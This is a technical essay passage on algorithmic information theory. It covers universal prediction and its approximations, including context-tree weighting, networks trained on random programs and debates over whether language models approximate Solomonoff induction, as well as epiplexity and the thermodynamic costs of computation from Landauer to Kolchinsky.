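NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and P is the class of problems that are easy to solve. Finding a seed that fits the data is an NP problem. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, and a fast algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, could find the 256-bit seed. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist, because NP problems might be hard only on rare inputs, or hard on typical inputs without providing the one-way functions that cryptography needs. Impagliazzo named these two possibilities Heuristica and Pessiland in 1995.

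| Situation | Efficient universal prediction |
|---|---|
| P = NP | Possible for every efficient source |
| P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on typical inputs (Heuristica) | Possible for every efficient source |
| Some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions (Pessiland) | Possible at least for most sources that an efficient process would pick |
| One-way functions exist | Impossible |

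The entry for Heuristica is new since 2025. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October that we don't yet know which of these situations we are in. Most cryptographers work on the assumption that we are in the last one. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the success of machine learning isn't evidence against this assumption, because practical learning algorithms aren't known to work on arbitrary efficient sources or to break standard cryptography.

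The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't rule out one-way functions either. The new 3-SAT algorithms still take more than polynomial time, and a one-way function only has to resist polynomial-time attacks. Their running time also depends on the number of variables in the formula, which is usually much larger than the number of bits in the seed. If the generator's circuit has 100,000 gates, the formula for finding the seed has about 100,000 variables. Even with C = 1, the running time given earlier for OpenAI's algorithm is about 2^99,000, while trying every 256-bit seed takes 2^256 runs of the generator.

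The refutation does rule out some functions that are extremely hard to invert. If a function of n bits has a circuit with at most a constant times n gates, the formula for inverting it has about as many variables as the circuit has gates, so inverting it can no longer require 2^(cn) steps for any constant c > 0. Cryptography doesn't need functions that are this easy to compute and this hard to invert.

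### Hardness without assumptions

The results above are all conditional because nobody has proved that K^t is hard to compute. When t is polynomial, such a proof would also prove P ≠ NP, because deciding whether K^t(x) is below a given value is a problem in NP. Anyone can check a proposed short program by running it for t steps to see whether it prints x.

Levin's Kt is different because it has no fixed time limit, so checking a solution may take exponential time. This makes hardness easier to prove, but the main problem, showing that no polynomial-time algorithm computes Kt, is still open. Goldberg and colleagues describe it as longstanding. Brandt (2024) notes in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity* that the known barriers to proofs in complexity theory don't explain why this proof is missing.

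For the randomized variant, rKt, there is a proof. It allows programs to toss coins, as long as they print x with high probability. Igor Oliveira proved in 2019 that no efficient randomized algorithm computes rKt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient algorithm could compute rKt. It would distinguish structured strings from random ones, and a known construction turns such a test into an efficient learner for every function that has a small circuit.
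2. If such a learner exists, then some problem that a randomized algorithm can solve in exponential time has no small circuits.
3. But small circuits can reduce every such problem to computing rKt. By the supposition, rKt itself has small circuits, so the problem in step 2 has them too.

The same argument for Kt would require a learner that uses no randomness, and nobody knows how to build one from an algorithm for Kt. Even a proof that Kt is hard to compute would tell us little about prediction. Like Oliveira's theorem, it would apply to the worst case and to programs that may run for exponential time, whereas the pseudorandom example requires typical strings from a fast program to be hard.

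### Predicting the sources that are predictable

Even if one-way functions exist, many sources are easy to predict. Hirahara and Nanashima describe a family of polynomial-time algorithms that is as universal as an efficient predictor can be, and their result relies on no unproven assumption. For any fixed accuracy and failure rate, if some efficient algorithm predicts a source, so does an algorithm from this family.

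It again works in blocks, but each block is only a constant times log n bits long. The algorithm runs U on the earlier blocks and a random program, repeating this with new random programs until the output begins with the bits of the current block seen so far. It then predicts the next bit of that output. A block of k bits needs about 2^k attempts, which is polynomial in n when k is a constant multiple of log n.

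The paper also proves that the sources this covers are the ones whose data can be compressed block by block, using fast programs with access to the earlier blocks, to a total length close to the source's entropy. The pseudorandom string can't be compressed this way if its generator is secure. Its seed would compress the whole string at once, but no fast program can recover the seed from the earlier blocks.

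The running time rises steeply with accuracy because more accurate predictions require longer blocks. Goldberg and colleagues give the time for each block as n^O(1/ε). If the constant in the exponent is 1, a sequence of n = 1,000 bits and an error of ε = 0.1 lead to about 10^30 attempts. Hirahara and Nanashima say that the algorithm may be too slow to be practical, because running everything on a universal machine adds a large constant factor.

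## What do usable approximations keep and give up?

Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor is slow because it still draws its hypotheses from all programs. Practical methods save time by narrowing the class of hypotheses, running only very small machines, or training a neural network to imitate the universal prior.

### Averaging over trees instead of programs

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, covers only sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits. The number of bits that matter can vary within a source. For example, the probability that the next bit is 0 might have one value after a 0, whatever came before it, another after 01 and a third after 11. These contexts are the leaves of a binary tree, and each leaf has its own probability.

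The predictor knows neither the tree nor the probabilities, so it averages over both. If a 0s and b 1s have followed a context so far, it gives a 0 the probability (a + ½)/(a + b + 1) the next time the context occurs. Multiplying these probabilities together gives P_KT, the probability of all the bits that followed that context. For the average over trees, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give this recursion:

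P(s) = ½ · P_KT(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s)

Here s is a context, and 0s and 1s are the same context with one earlier bit added. The recursion gives equal weight to treating s as a leaf and to splitting it. Contexts at depth D can't be split further, so for them P(s) = P_KT(s). The value for the empty context is the probability of the whole string.

For the data 0101010101, with D = 2 and 0s assumed before the first bit, the values are:

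| Context | 0s and 1s that followed | P_KT | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0 and 4 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 01 | 4 and 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 11 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 5 | 0.0205 | 0.0273 |
| 1 | 4 and 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Empty | 5 and 5 | 0.00024 | 0.00386 |

A tree that uses no earlier bits assigns the data a probability of 0.00024. The trees that use the previous bit assign the data a probability of 0.0273 × 0.273, or about 0.0075, so they now have 97% of the weight. After a 1, these trees assign a 90% probability to a 0, and the combined forecast of a 0 is 88.8%.

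A new bit changes the counts only for the contexts that match the most recent bits, one at each depth, so an update takes time proportional to D. The average is still exact and covers every tree. There are 5 trees for D = 2 and 677 for D = 4, and for D = 24 their number has almost three million digits.

The method also keeps a version of Solomonoff's guarantee. Each tree has prior weight 2^-Γ, where Γ is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. The predictor's total log loss is therefore at most Γ bits higher than if it had used the best tree from the start, where Γ is that tree's count. The same argument shows that M dominates every computable source, with program length in place of tree size.

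The method gives up every pattern that needs a longer memory or a calculation. Suppose a sequence repeats 999 0s followed by a 1. A short program prints it, so M makes a limited number of errors. A tree of depth 24 uses only the last 24 symbols, which are all 0s before each 1 but also before 975 of the 0s in each round. It therefore keeps giving the 1 a probability of about 1/976, however much data it processes.

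Context-tree weighting made it possible to build a working version of Hutter's reward-seeking agent AIXI. Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and David Silver described this agent, MC-AIXI, in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011) and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). The agent's tree predicts the bits that encode its observations and rewards, using its own actions only as context. To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from the tree and compares their rewards. The tree stores only the contexts that have occurred, far fewer than the 2^D in a full tree of depth D. The agent learned small games such as tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. It was general in that one program learned all of these games, but its hypotheses were trees rather than arbitrary programs.

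### Running every small machine

The coding theorem method estimates the algorithmic entropy of short strings by counting. It relies on Levin's coding theorem:

K(x) = −log2 m(x) + a constant

where m(x) is the probability that U, fed random bits, outputs exactly x and halts. If many machines out of a large collection output x, the method assigns x a low algorithmic entropy. A string that comes from one in a thousand of the halting machines gets an estimate of about 10 bits.

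Fernando Soler-Toscano, Hector Zenil and colleagues applied the method to all Turing machines with five states and two symbols in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012). Such a machine has ten rules with 22 options each, which gives 22^10 machines, or about 2.7 × 10^13. Symmetries meant they had to run only about 10^13 of them, and they stopped each run after 500 steps. This cut-off excludes some machines that do halt, including the five-state record holder, which halts after 47 million steps. A speed prior would instead penalize longer runs gradually.

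These frequencies are probably not algorithmic probabilities. The method counts every machine equally, as if each had a program of about 45 bits. Simple strings still get higher frequencies because more machines produce them, but no complexity estimate can exceed 45 bits. A more basic problem is that the constant in the coding theorem depends on the universal machine. The method gives useful figures for strings of about a dozen bits, but an interpreter that translates between two machines can easily be longer than that, so the theorem guarantees nothing for strings this short.

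*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), a forerunner of the method, expressed the hope of a stable definition "independent of any constant". It compared Turing machines with cellular automata, rows of cells that all update by one local rule, and found that they ranked four-bit strings similarly, with some exceptions. Other universal machines may rank them differently. Strings also ended up grouped with their mirror images, which the paper presents as support for the method. A complete collection of machines would show this grouping anyway, because exchanging left and right in a machine's rules produces another machine of the same size with the output reversed.

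Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that an explicit choice of machine can at least be studied, and that rankings have been stable across several kinds of machine. They concede that the constant can matter a lot for short strings and that the method can favor a short but wrong explanation.

The method also scales badly, since exponentially more computing power extends the length and number of the strings only linearly, according to the 2012 paper. Moving from five states to six would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600. For longer strings, Zenil and colleagues use a block decomposition method, which cuts the string into short pieces and sums their estimates, with repeated pieces adding much less to the total. It can miss any rule that connects one piece with another. For example,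 the digits of π would look complex in every piece, although one short program prints them all.

### Training a network on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate the universal mixture with a neural network. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. Running the programs takes a lot of computation, but mainly during training. Afterwards the network makes each prediction with a fixed amount of computation, without searching for a program.

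The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the distribution that generated the data. If the data come from random programs on U, with limits on program length, running time and output length, that distribution is a computable version of M, the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in such data converge to the normalized universal prior as the number of samples and all three limits grow. A network that matched the frequencies would converge too, but this assumes that the network can represent the distribution and that training finds it, which they call unrealistic.

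They also prove that the programs needn't come from fair coin tosses. Under mild conditions, any computable distribution that gives every possible beginning of a program a positive probability yields the universal prior of some other universal machine. This matters in practice because only about 0.02% of random programs produced an output that wasn't simple and regular. Choosing better instruction probabilities raised that share to 2.5%, but they had not yet retrained their networks on the new data.

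The experiments used a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print at most 256 symbols. The team trained five kinds of network in three sizes, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. Only about 13,000 of these would have been irregular at the original rate.

The clearest result came from a separate test on data from random context trees, where context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. On 256-bit sequences, the largest transformer, the type of network used in language models, matched context-tree weighting. The largest long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, came close. So a network can learn to average over a huge class of hypotheses without anyone programming the recursion that context-tree weighting uses.

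The results on random programs are harder to interpret because nobody can compute the exact answer for comparison. Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction, which they found by shortening the program that generated each sequence and counting about 2.8 bits for each remaining instruction. All the networks did better than this bound, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. But the bound includes only one program per output, whereas the mixture M includes every program that prints it. Since no predictor can beat M on average on data drawn from M, the networks' success mainly shows that the bound is loose, not how close they came to M.

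The networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than random guessing on tasks they had not seen. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, the transformers improved most, but the gain in accuracy was small.

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions deteriorated quickly after symbol 256, while the LSTMs' deteriorated least. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, citing *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), attributes the transformers' failure to positional encoding, the signals that mark each symbol's place in the sequence. If so, a better design of that component might fix the problem. But these transformers did not keep learning as the data grew, whereas the convergence theorem guarantees that M does.

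### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that training language models approximates the universal prior, although the models learn from text that people wrote rather than from random programs. A language model can compress a string to about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gives the string. The compressed string and its decoding instructions together form a program that prints the original. Wan and Mei add up the weights of such programs and prove that the total is at most M(x). As training lowers the model's loss, the compressed strings get shorter and the total rises.

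Zenil and colleagues accept the inequality but point out that a rising lower bound needn't approach M, because the programs built from one language model could remain a tiny part of the sum. In a later version of their argument, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that the constructed prior is already close to M, which is the point in dispute. Zenil and colleagues also note that minimizing log loss only makes a model match its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks were trained toward a universal mixture because their training data came from random programs. The loss itself doesn't favor short programs, though a network could still learn to do so.

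*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) is right to object to the general theorem, since there is "no general mathematical equivalence" between Solomonoff induction and transformers. Experiments are needed to determine whether particular models behave like a universal mixture, and the results so far are less decisive.

Wan and Mei found that models improved more after further training on examples they had predicted badly than on ones they had predicted well. This fits the idea that surprising data cause larger Bayesian updates. But training by log loss generally makes larger corrections where the model was more wrong, so the result would be unsurprising even in a model unrelated to Solomonoff induction.

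Zenil and colleagues tested predictors on 48 simple bit-generating rules chosen from a collection of 11,250. Each predictor saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64.

| Predictor | Bits correct | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all rules that fit | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| More weight for shorter programs | 65.4% | 10.4% |
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0% |
| Context-tree weighting | 53.8% | 2.1% |

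The predictors in the first two rows had the list of possible rules, which included the right one, while the transformer had only the 16 bits to learn from. The comparison shows the value of a good list of hypotheses. It doesn't test a network already trained on millions of programs, and Zenil and colleagues say that their small transformer doesn't represent a large language model. The Solomonoff-style weighting did worse than equal weights, so the test is poor evidence for preferring short programs.

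Their test of real language models is more relevant. They tested 26 versions of models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of digits from a class of 177,591 programs, and compared their log loss with that of a simple code that predicts each digit from past frequencies. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than log2(10), or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the bound settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

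The choice of 0.1 matters because M itself could be up to about 100 bits behind the simple code if the code's program took 100 bits. A fixed gap of 7 to 13 bits would correspond to a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192, which is compatible with a universal mixture, but a gap that grew forever would not be. The models also gave probability to symbols other than digits, so part of their loss may come from having to learn which symbols were allowed. The results are evidence against most of these models being universal predictors in this setting, but they are inconclusive for the best ones.

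Universality would also mean learning from any kind of data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image and audio data. They found that even small models could learn several kinds of data at once, but that the models generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen.

An approximation can do very badly on rare sources, but changing the training data can partly make up for this on chosen tasks. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* also shows that if a fraction λ of the training data comes from a chosen family of tasks, the average extra error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, where η is the predictor's excess log loss on the training mixture. With λ = 0.1, η is multiplied by 10, however rare the tasks were before. This approach requires knowing in advance which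 tasks will matter, which a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Separating structure from apparent randomness

Large language models compress data well, but Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues note that these models do worse than standard compression programs when their parameters count toward the compressed size. A description of data has to include both the model and the bits it fails to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses these two parts to define how much structure a learner with limited time can find.

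Let X be a random string from some source, and let T be a time limit. Among all programs P that can both sample strings and calculate their probabilities within time T, choose the one that minimizes

length(P) + expected value of log2(1/P(X))

The length of this best program is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X), and it measures the structure worth putting into a model. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random.

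A million fair coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes a fair coin. An alternating pattern has little of either. K is high for the first and low for the second, but it combines structure and randomness in a single number, so a long string can have high K because it is a complex design or because it is noise.

K also doesn't measure how random a string looks to a real observer. The billion pseudorandom bits from a 256-bit seed, for example, have low algorithmic entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a secure generator with a random seed, the polynomial-time entropy nearly equals the number of output bits, while the epiplexity is almost constant. The theorem requires a random seed because, if X were one fixed output, the best program could contain the seed and the apparent randomness would disappear.

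An older measure, sophistication, separates structure from randomness without a time limit. But it has the same problem with pseudorandom strings, and an incompleteness theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, so do sources with growing epiplexity, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic in the length of the data. They argue from measurements that ordinary data contain much more epiplexity.

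Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so researchers use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. The simpler estimate adds up, over the training data, the loss at each point in training minus the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per symbol to 4 over a million symbols, the estimate is 3 million bits. This estimate is heuristic because it doesn't guarantee that a program of that length exists and runs within the time limit. A more rigorous method has a trained network generate data for a second one, and counts the bits needed to specify those data to someone who has the second network. The rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order.

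In one experiment, networks had to predict the state of a 64-cell cellular automaton after 48 steps. Each of the three rules tested takes only eight bits to write down, so they are about equally simple as measured by K.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low |
| 30 | High | Low |
| 54 | Medium | High |

Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern that the networks learned quickly. The networks could not predict rule 30's output at all. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide, and the networks kept improving as they learned more about these shapes.

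The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games that listed either the moves or the final position first. A short program converts one format into the other, so their algorithmic entropies are almost equal. But working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse, and at larger computing budgets, putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging who was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles.

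Measured the same way, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games had less and small images had the least, although the images had the most total information. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. The measurements are consistent with that, but they cover few kinds of data. Epiplexity also doesn't indicate whether the structure a network has learned is useful for a given task, and a better learning method could divide the same data differently between structure and randomness.

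More computing power can reduce the structure a learner needs. In another experiment with rule 54, networks that predicted the final state directly rose in epiplexity as their computing budget grew, because they learned more about the shapes and their collisions. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the short rule itself and simulated it.

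## Does the energy a computation needs follow from algorithmic entropy?

The computing budgets in these experiments count operations, but a physical machine also needs energy. Algorithmic entropy, a measure of information, gives only a lower limit on the heat a computation releases, based on how much information it destroys. This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, and a computation that destroys no information need not release any heat.

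### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. A memory cell that held either a 0 or a 1 holds a 0 afterwards, so two possible pasts lead to the same present. At the microscopic level, the laws of physics never merge two states into one. The difference between the two pasts must therefore survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. At temperature T, this takes at least

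kT ln 2

of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so erasing a gigabyte of random data releases at least 2.3 × 10^-11 joules. Real computers use far more. Vitányi (2005), in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, put the energy of one bit operation at about 10^-17 joules, or 3,500 times the minimum. Around 1940 it had been about 10^-2 joules.

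John von Neumann reputedly thought that every elementary operation had to dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer concluded that only logically irreversible operations have to, meaning those whose inputs can't be worked out from their outputs. Flipping a bit is reversible, but replacing two bits with a single bit that is 1 only if both were 1 is not, because a 0 could have come from three different inputs.

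For such partial losses, the average heat is at least kT ln 2 times the drop in Shannon entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a state when the probabilities of the possible states are known. If the four inputs in the example are equally likely, the entropy drops from 2 bits to 0.81, so the minimum average heat is 1.19 kT ln 2, or 3.4 × 10^-21 joules.

The bound therefore depends on the probabilities of the inputs. Kolchinsky (2023), in *Generalized Zurek's bound on the cost of an individual classical or quantum computation*, considers a process that resets a 10^11-bit hard drive to zeros. If all contents are equally likely, the minimum energy is 2.9 × 10^-10 joules. If the drive is certain to hold one particular sequence, its Shannon entropy is zero both before and after the reset, so the minimum is zero. Landauer's bound thus gives no minimum energy for a single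 computation unless we assume something about where the input came from.

### Computing without erasing

Any computation can avoid erasing bits as it runs. Yves Lecerf showed this in 1963 and Charles Bennett, independently, in 1973. Bennett's method has three stages:

1. Run the program and record every step on a separate history tape, so that no information is lost.
2. Copy the output into blank memory. This is reversible, because a machine that knows it has two identical copies can use one to clear the other.
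3. Run the program backward with the help of the history tape. This clears the tape and restores the input.

The machine ends with only the input and the output. The number of steps grows only by a constant factor, but the tape must hold an entry for every step. A program that takes 10^12 steps in a megabyte of memory would need room for 10^12 entries.

In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory by storing checkpoints, which are complete copies of the machine's state. To advance two segments from checkpoint A to checkpoint C, the machine computes the halfway checkpoint B from A, then C from B. It then computes B from A again and uses the result to clear the stored B. The machine has done three segments' work to advance by two, and only A and C remain in memory.

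This procedure, applied recursively, covers 2^k segments with 3^k segment computations and about k + 1 stored checkpoints. For 1,024 segments, it takes 59,049 segment computations, about 58 times as many as an ordinary run, but stores about 11 checkpoints instead of the full history.

In *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation*, Li and Vitányi analyze this as a game with pebbles on a row of numbered squares. A player may place or remove a pebble on a square only if the square before it has one. They prove that n pebbles can reach square 2^n − 1 but no further, so no strategy in this game needs fewer checkpoints than Bennett's.

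They also calculate how much memory a few erasures would save. If a checkpoint takes S bits, storing k fewer checkpoints requires erasing at most (2^(k+2) − 1) · S bits. This maximum roughly doubles with each further checkpoint omitted. With one-megabyte checkpoints, saving three megabytes of memory means erasing up to 31 megabytes. Erasing all 31 releases at least 7 × 10^-13 joules.

Li and Vitányi conjectured that every reversible simulation of an ordinary program amounts to this game. Vitányi reports that the conjecture was wrong, because another method needs hardly more memory than the original program, although its running time is exponential in the size of that memory. Later methods fall between these two in time and memory. When he wrote, nobody knew whether a reversible simulation could come close to the original program in both.

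Reversible logic removes only the minimum heat that Landauer identified. Vitányi points out that a reversible computer built with existing technology would still give off heat. Many proposed designs reduce this heat by switching slowly, but it falls to zero only if the switching takes infinitely long.

Memory also fills up eventually, and the machine then has to erase something. Li and Vitányi compare this to garbage collection, which takes less energy if the garbage is compacted first. To erase a string x, a machine can reversibly replace it with its shortest program and erase that instead, so the minimum it must erase is about K(x) bits rather than the full length of x.

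No machine can find the shortest program for every string, but a machine can find the shortest one that prints x within a time limit t by trying all the candidates. This takes about 2^n · t steps if x has n bits. The number of bits left to erase is then the length of that program, K^t(x), which shrinks as the time limit grows. Li and Vitányi prove that, for every large enough n, some n-bit string has a series of ½√n increasing time limits, each of which allows fewer irreversible bit operations than the one before. If a million bits is long enough, the series has 500 time limits. These limits are exponential, so the theorem proves that the trade-off exists but doesn't offer a practical way to save energy.

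### A limit on speed, not on heat

Quantum mechanics relates energy to computing in a different way. Two quantum states are fully distinguishable if some measurement can always tell them apart. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system can't move between two such states arbitrarily fast. If its average energy is E, measured from the lowest energy it can have, the change takes at least

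h / (4E)

seconds, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. A quantum state combines energy levels E_n with probabilities p_n. After time t, the overlap between the new state and the original one has two parts, the sums of p_n cos(z_n) and of p_n sin(z_n), where z_n = 2πE_n t/h. For every z ≥ 0,

cos z ≥ 1 − (2/π)(z + sin z)

Averaging this inequality over the levels turns the term (2/π)z into 4Et/h. If the two states are fully distinguishable, both sums are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/(4E).

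If every step of a computation has to produce a fully distinguishable state, a machine with one joule of energy can take at most 6 × 10^33 steps per second. Levin search for the 100-bit program described earlier takes up to 2.6 × 10^33 steps, so this limit would allow a one-joule machine to finish the search in under half a second.

The limit bounds speed rather than heat because the machine doesn't use up the joule. The energy has to be present while the machine runs, but the same joule can drive the next second's steps. Landauer's bound applies to heat that leaves the machine and doesn't depend on time. If each step of the search erased one bit, the machine would release at least 7.5 × 10^12 joules of heat, about two hours' output from a large power station. Computing reversibly would bring that minimum close to zero.

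*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) expresses the limit as a product of energy and time. A computation of N steps needs at least N · h/4 joule-seconds, so this minimum grows in proportion to the ordinary running time. The paper also argues that quantum computers reach the limit if the energy includes only that of the interactions that carry out the operations. Few physical states evolve at the maximum speed, though. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a mixture cannot evolve at that speed if every quantum state of the system has some probability in it.

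*Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes how Lloyd used the theorem to derive a speed limit for any computer with a given energy. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, objects to treating the time between distinguishable states as the minimum time for a computational step. He constructs quantum systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. The theorem about states still holds, but a limit on computation needs further assumptions, such as limits on how densely information can be stored and how fast it can travel, so the figure of 6 × 10^33 steps per second depends on more than energy.

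### The cost of a single computation

In 1989 the physicist Wojciech Zurek proposed a version of Landauer's bound for a single computation, without any probabilities for the input. It uses conditional algorithmic entropy, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it is given y. Zurek claimed that a computation that turns the input x into the output y must release at least

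kT ln 2 · K(x|y)

of heat, up to a constant that doesn't depend on x or y. The quantity runs from output back to input because it measures what the computation has lost. If a machine adds two random 1,000-bit numbers and keeps only the sum, reconstructing the pair takes about 1,000 further bits, so the minimum heat is about 2.9 × 10^-18 joules.

Multiplying two large primes loses almost no information. A short program can recover the primes by factoring the product, however long that takes, so K(x|y) is close to zero, and so is the minimum heat. But a machine that is to end with only the product has to clear the primes, and it can reach that minimum only if it can compute them from the product. A machine that can't factor the product can still divide it by one prime and use the result to clear the other. It then has to erase the remaining prime, which releases about as much heat as the addition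 did if each prime has 1,000 bits.

In Zurek's argument, the machine first turns x reversibly into y and an extra string s, then erases s. Because the first step is reversible, x can be recovered from y and s, so s is at least about K(x|y) bits long. By Landauer's bound, erasing each bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

Kolchinsky found two mistakes in the last step. First, Landauer's bound sets a minimum on the average heat over many possible strings, and a device designed for one particular s can erase that string without producing any heat. Second, the device needs the length of s. If it measures the length, it must later erase the measurement, which produces additional heat that grows with the logarithm of the length.

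His corrected bound includes what the original left out:

heat / (kT ln 2) + log2(1/p(y|x)) + K(P) + a constant ≥ K(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the device turns x into y, so the second term measures noise. The protocol P completely specifies how the device works and the heat bath around it. K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes its behavior. The constant depends only on the universal machine.

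To prove this, Kolchinsky considers the same protocol run backward from y, which returns to x with some probability r. The heat, in units of kT ln 2, plus the noise is at least log2(1/r), by a standard argument from the physics of small systems. Anyone who knows y and the protocol can calculate this return probability for every input and give more likely inputs shorter codes. The code for x then has about log2(1/r) bits. This code and a program for the protocol are enough to reconstruct x from y, so together they must have at least about K(x|y) bits.

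Kolchinsky compares four ways of replacing an incompressible n-bit string x with zeros. The table gives the three requirements in bits and omits small terms.

| Method | Heat | Noise | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every possible string to zeros | n | 0 | 0 |
| Let the memory randomize itself | 0 | n | 0 |
| Swap x with the string of zeros, leaving all others alone | 0 | 0 | n |
| Hold the memory at x, then slowly let it randomize | −n | n | n |

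The values in each row add up to n. A memory that randomizes itself ends up with all zeros only once in 2^n attempts. The swap always works and releases no heat, but the device's design must contain all n bits of x. The last method absorbs heat from its surroundings, but it is as unreliable as the second and its design must also contain x.

Only one of the three quantities is energy, so K(x|y) alone doesn't determine the heat of a single computation. Zurek's bound holds again if one simple, reliable device has to handle every input. Kolchinsky also assumes that a program can calculate the protocol's behavior to any accuracy. Every device that could be built satisfies this assumption if the physical Church-Turing thesis, that programs can compute anything physical processes can, is true.

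### Heat as excess program length

The corrected bound covers any device and any single input. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, had already studied devices that run every program on a universal machine. They began by working out which patterns of heat are physically possible. Let q(p) be the heat released on input p, in units of kT ln 2. A device with this pattern can exist, as far as thermodynamics is concerned, if and only if, for every output y,

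sum of 2^-q(p) over all inputs p that lead to y ≤ 1

If two inputs lead to the same output, for example, the device could release 1 unit of heat on each. It could also release 2 units on one and 0.42 on the other, because 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. A designer can therefore reduce the heat released on some inputs by increasing it on others.

Their "coin-flipping" device favors short programs. It wastes no energy, in the sense of being thermodynamically reversible, when its programs come from fair coin tosses, as they do in the universal prior. Its heat is

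q(p) = length(p) + log2 m(y)

where m(y) is the probability of the output y in Levin's coding theorem. Suppose that only three programs output y, with 12, 18 and 20 bits. Then m(y) is 261 units of 2^-20, and the three programs release 0.03, 6.03 and 8.03 units of heat. By the theorem, log2 m(y) is −K(y) up to a constant, so

heat = kT ln 2 · (length(p) − K(y)) + a constant

The heat is thus proportional to how many bits longer the program is than the shortest one. Printing a million 1s with a program that lists every 1 releases nearly a million units, or 2.9 × 10^-15 joules, while printing them with a short loop releases almost none.

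Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the thermodynamic complexity of y as the least heat that must be released to produce it. For this device it never exceeds a fixed constant, because the shortest program for y always releases a bounded amount of heat, even though K(y) has no upper limit. Producing a string with an algorithmic entropy of a trillion bits from its shortest program therefore releases at most a constant more heat than producing a simple string.

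The average heat over random programs is nevertheless infinite. Each program that halts releases a finite amount, but long programs are common enough, and release enough heat, for the average to diverge. Kolchinsky and Wolpert prove this from the general form of Landauer's bound. The entropy of random programs exceeds the entropy of their outputs by an infinite amount, so no device could make the average finite. The average length and running time of random programs that halt are also infinite.

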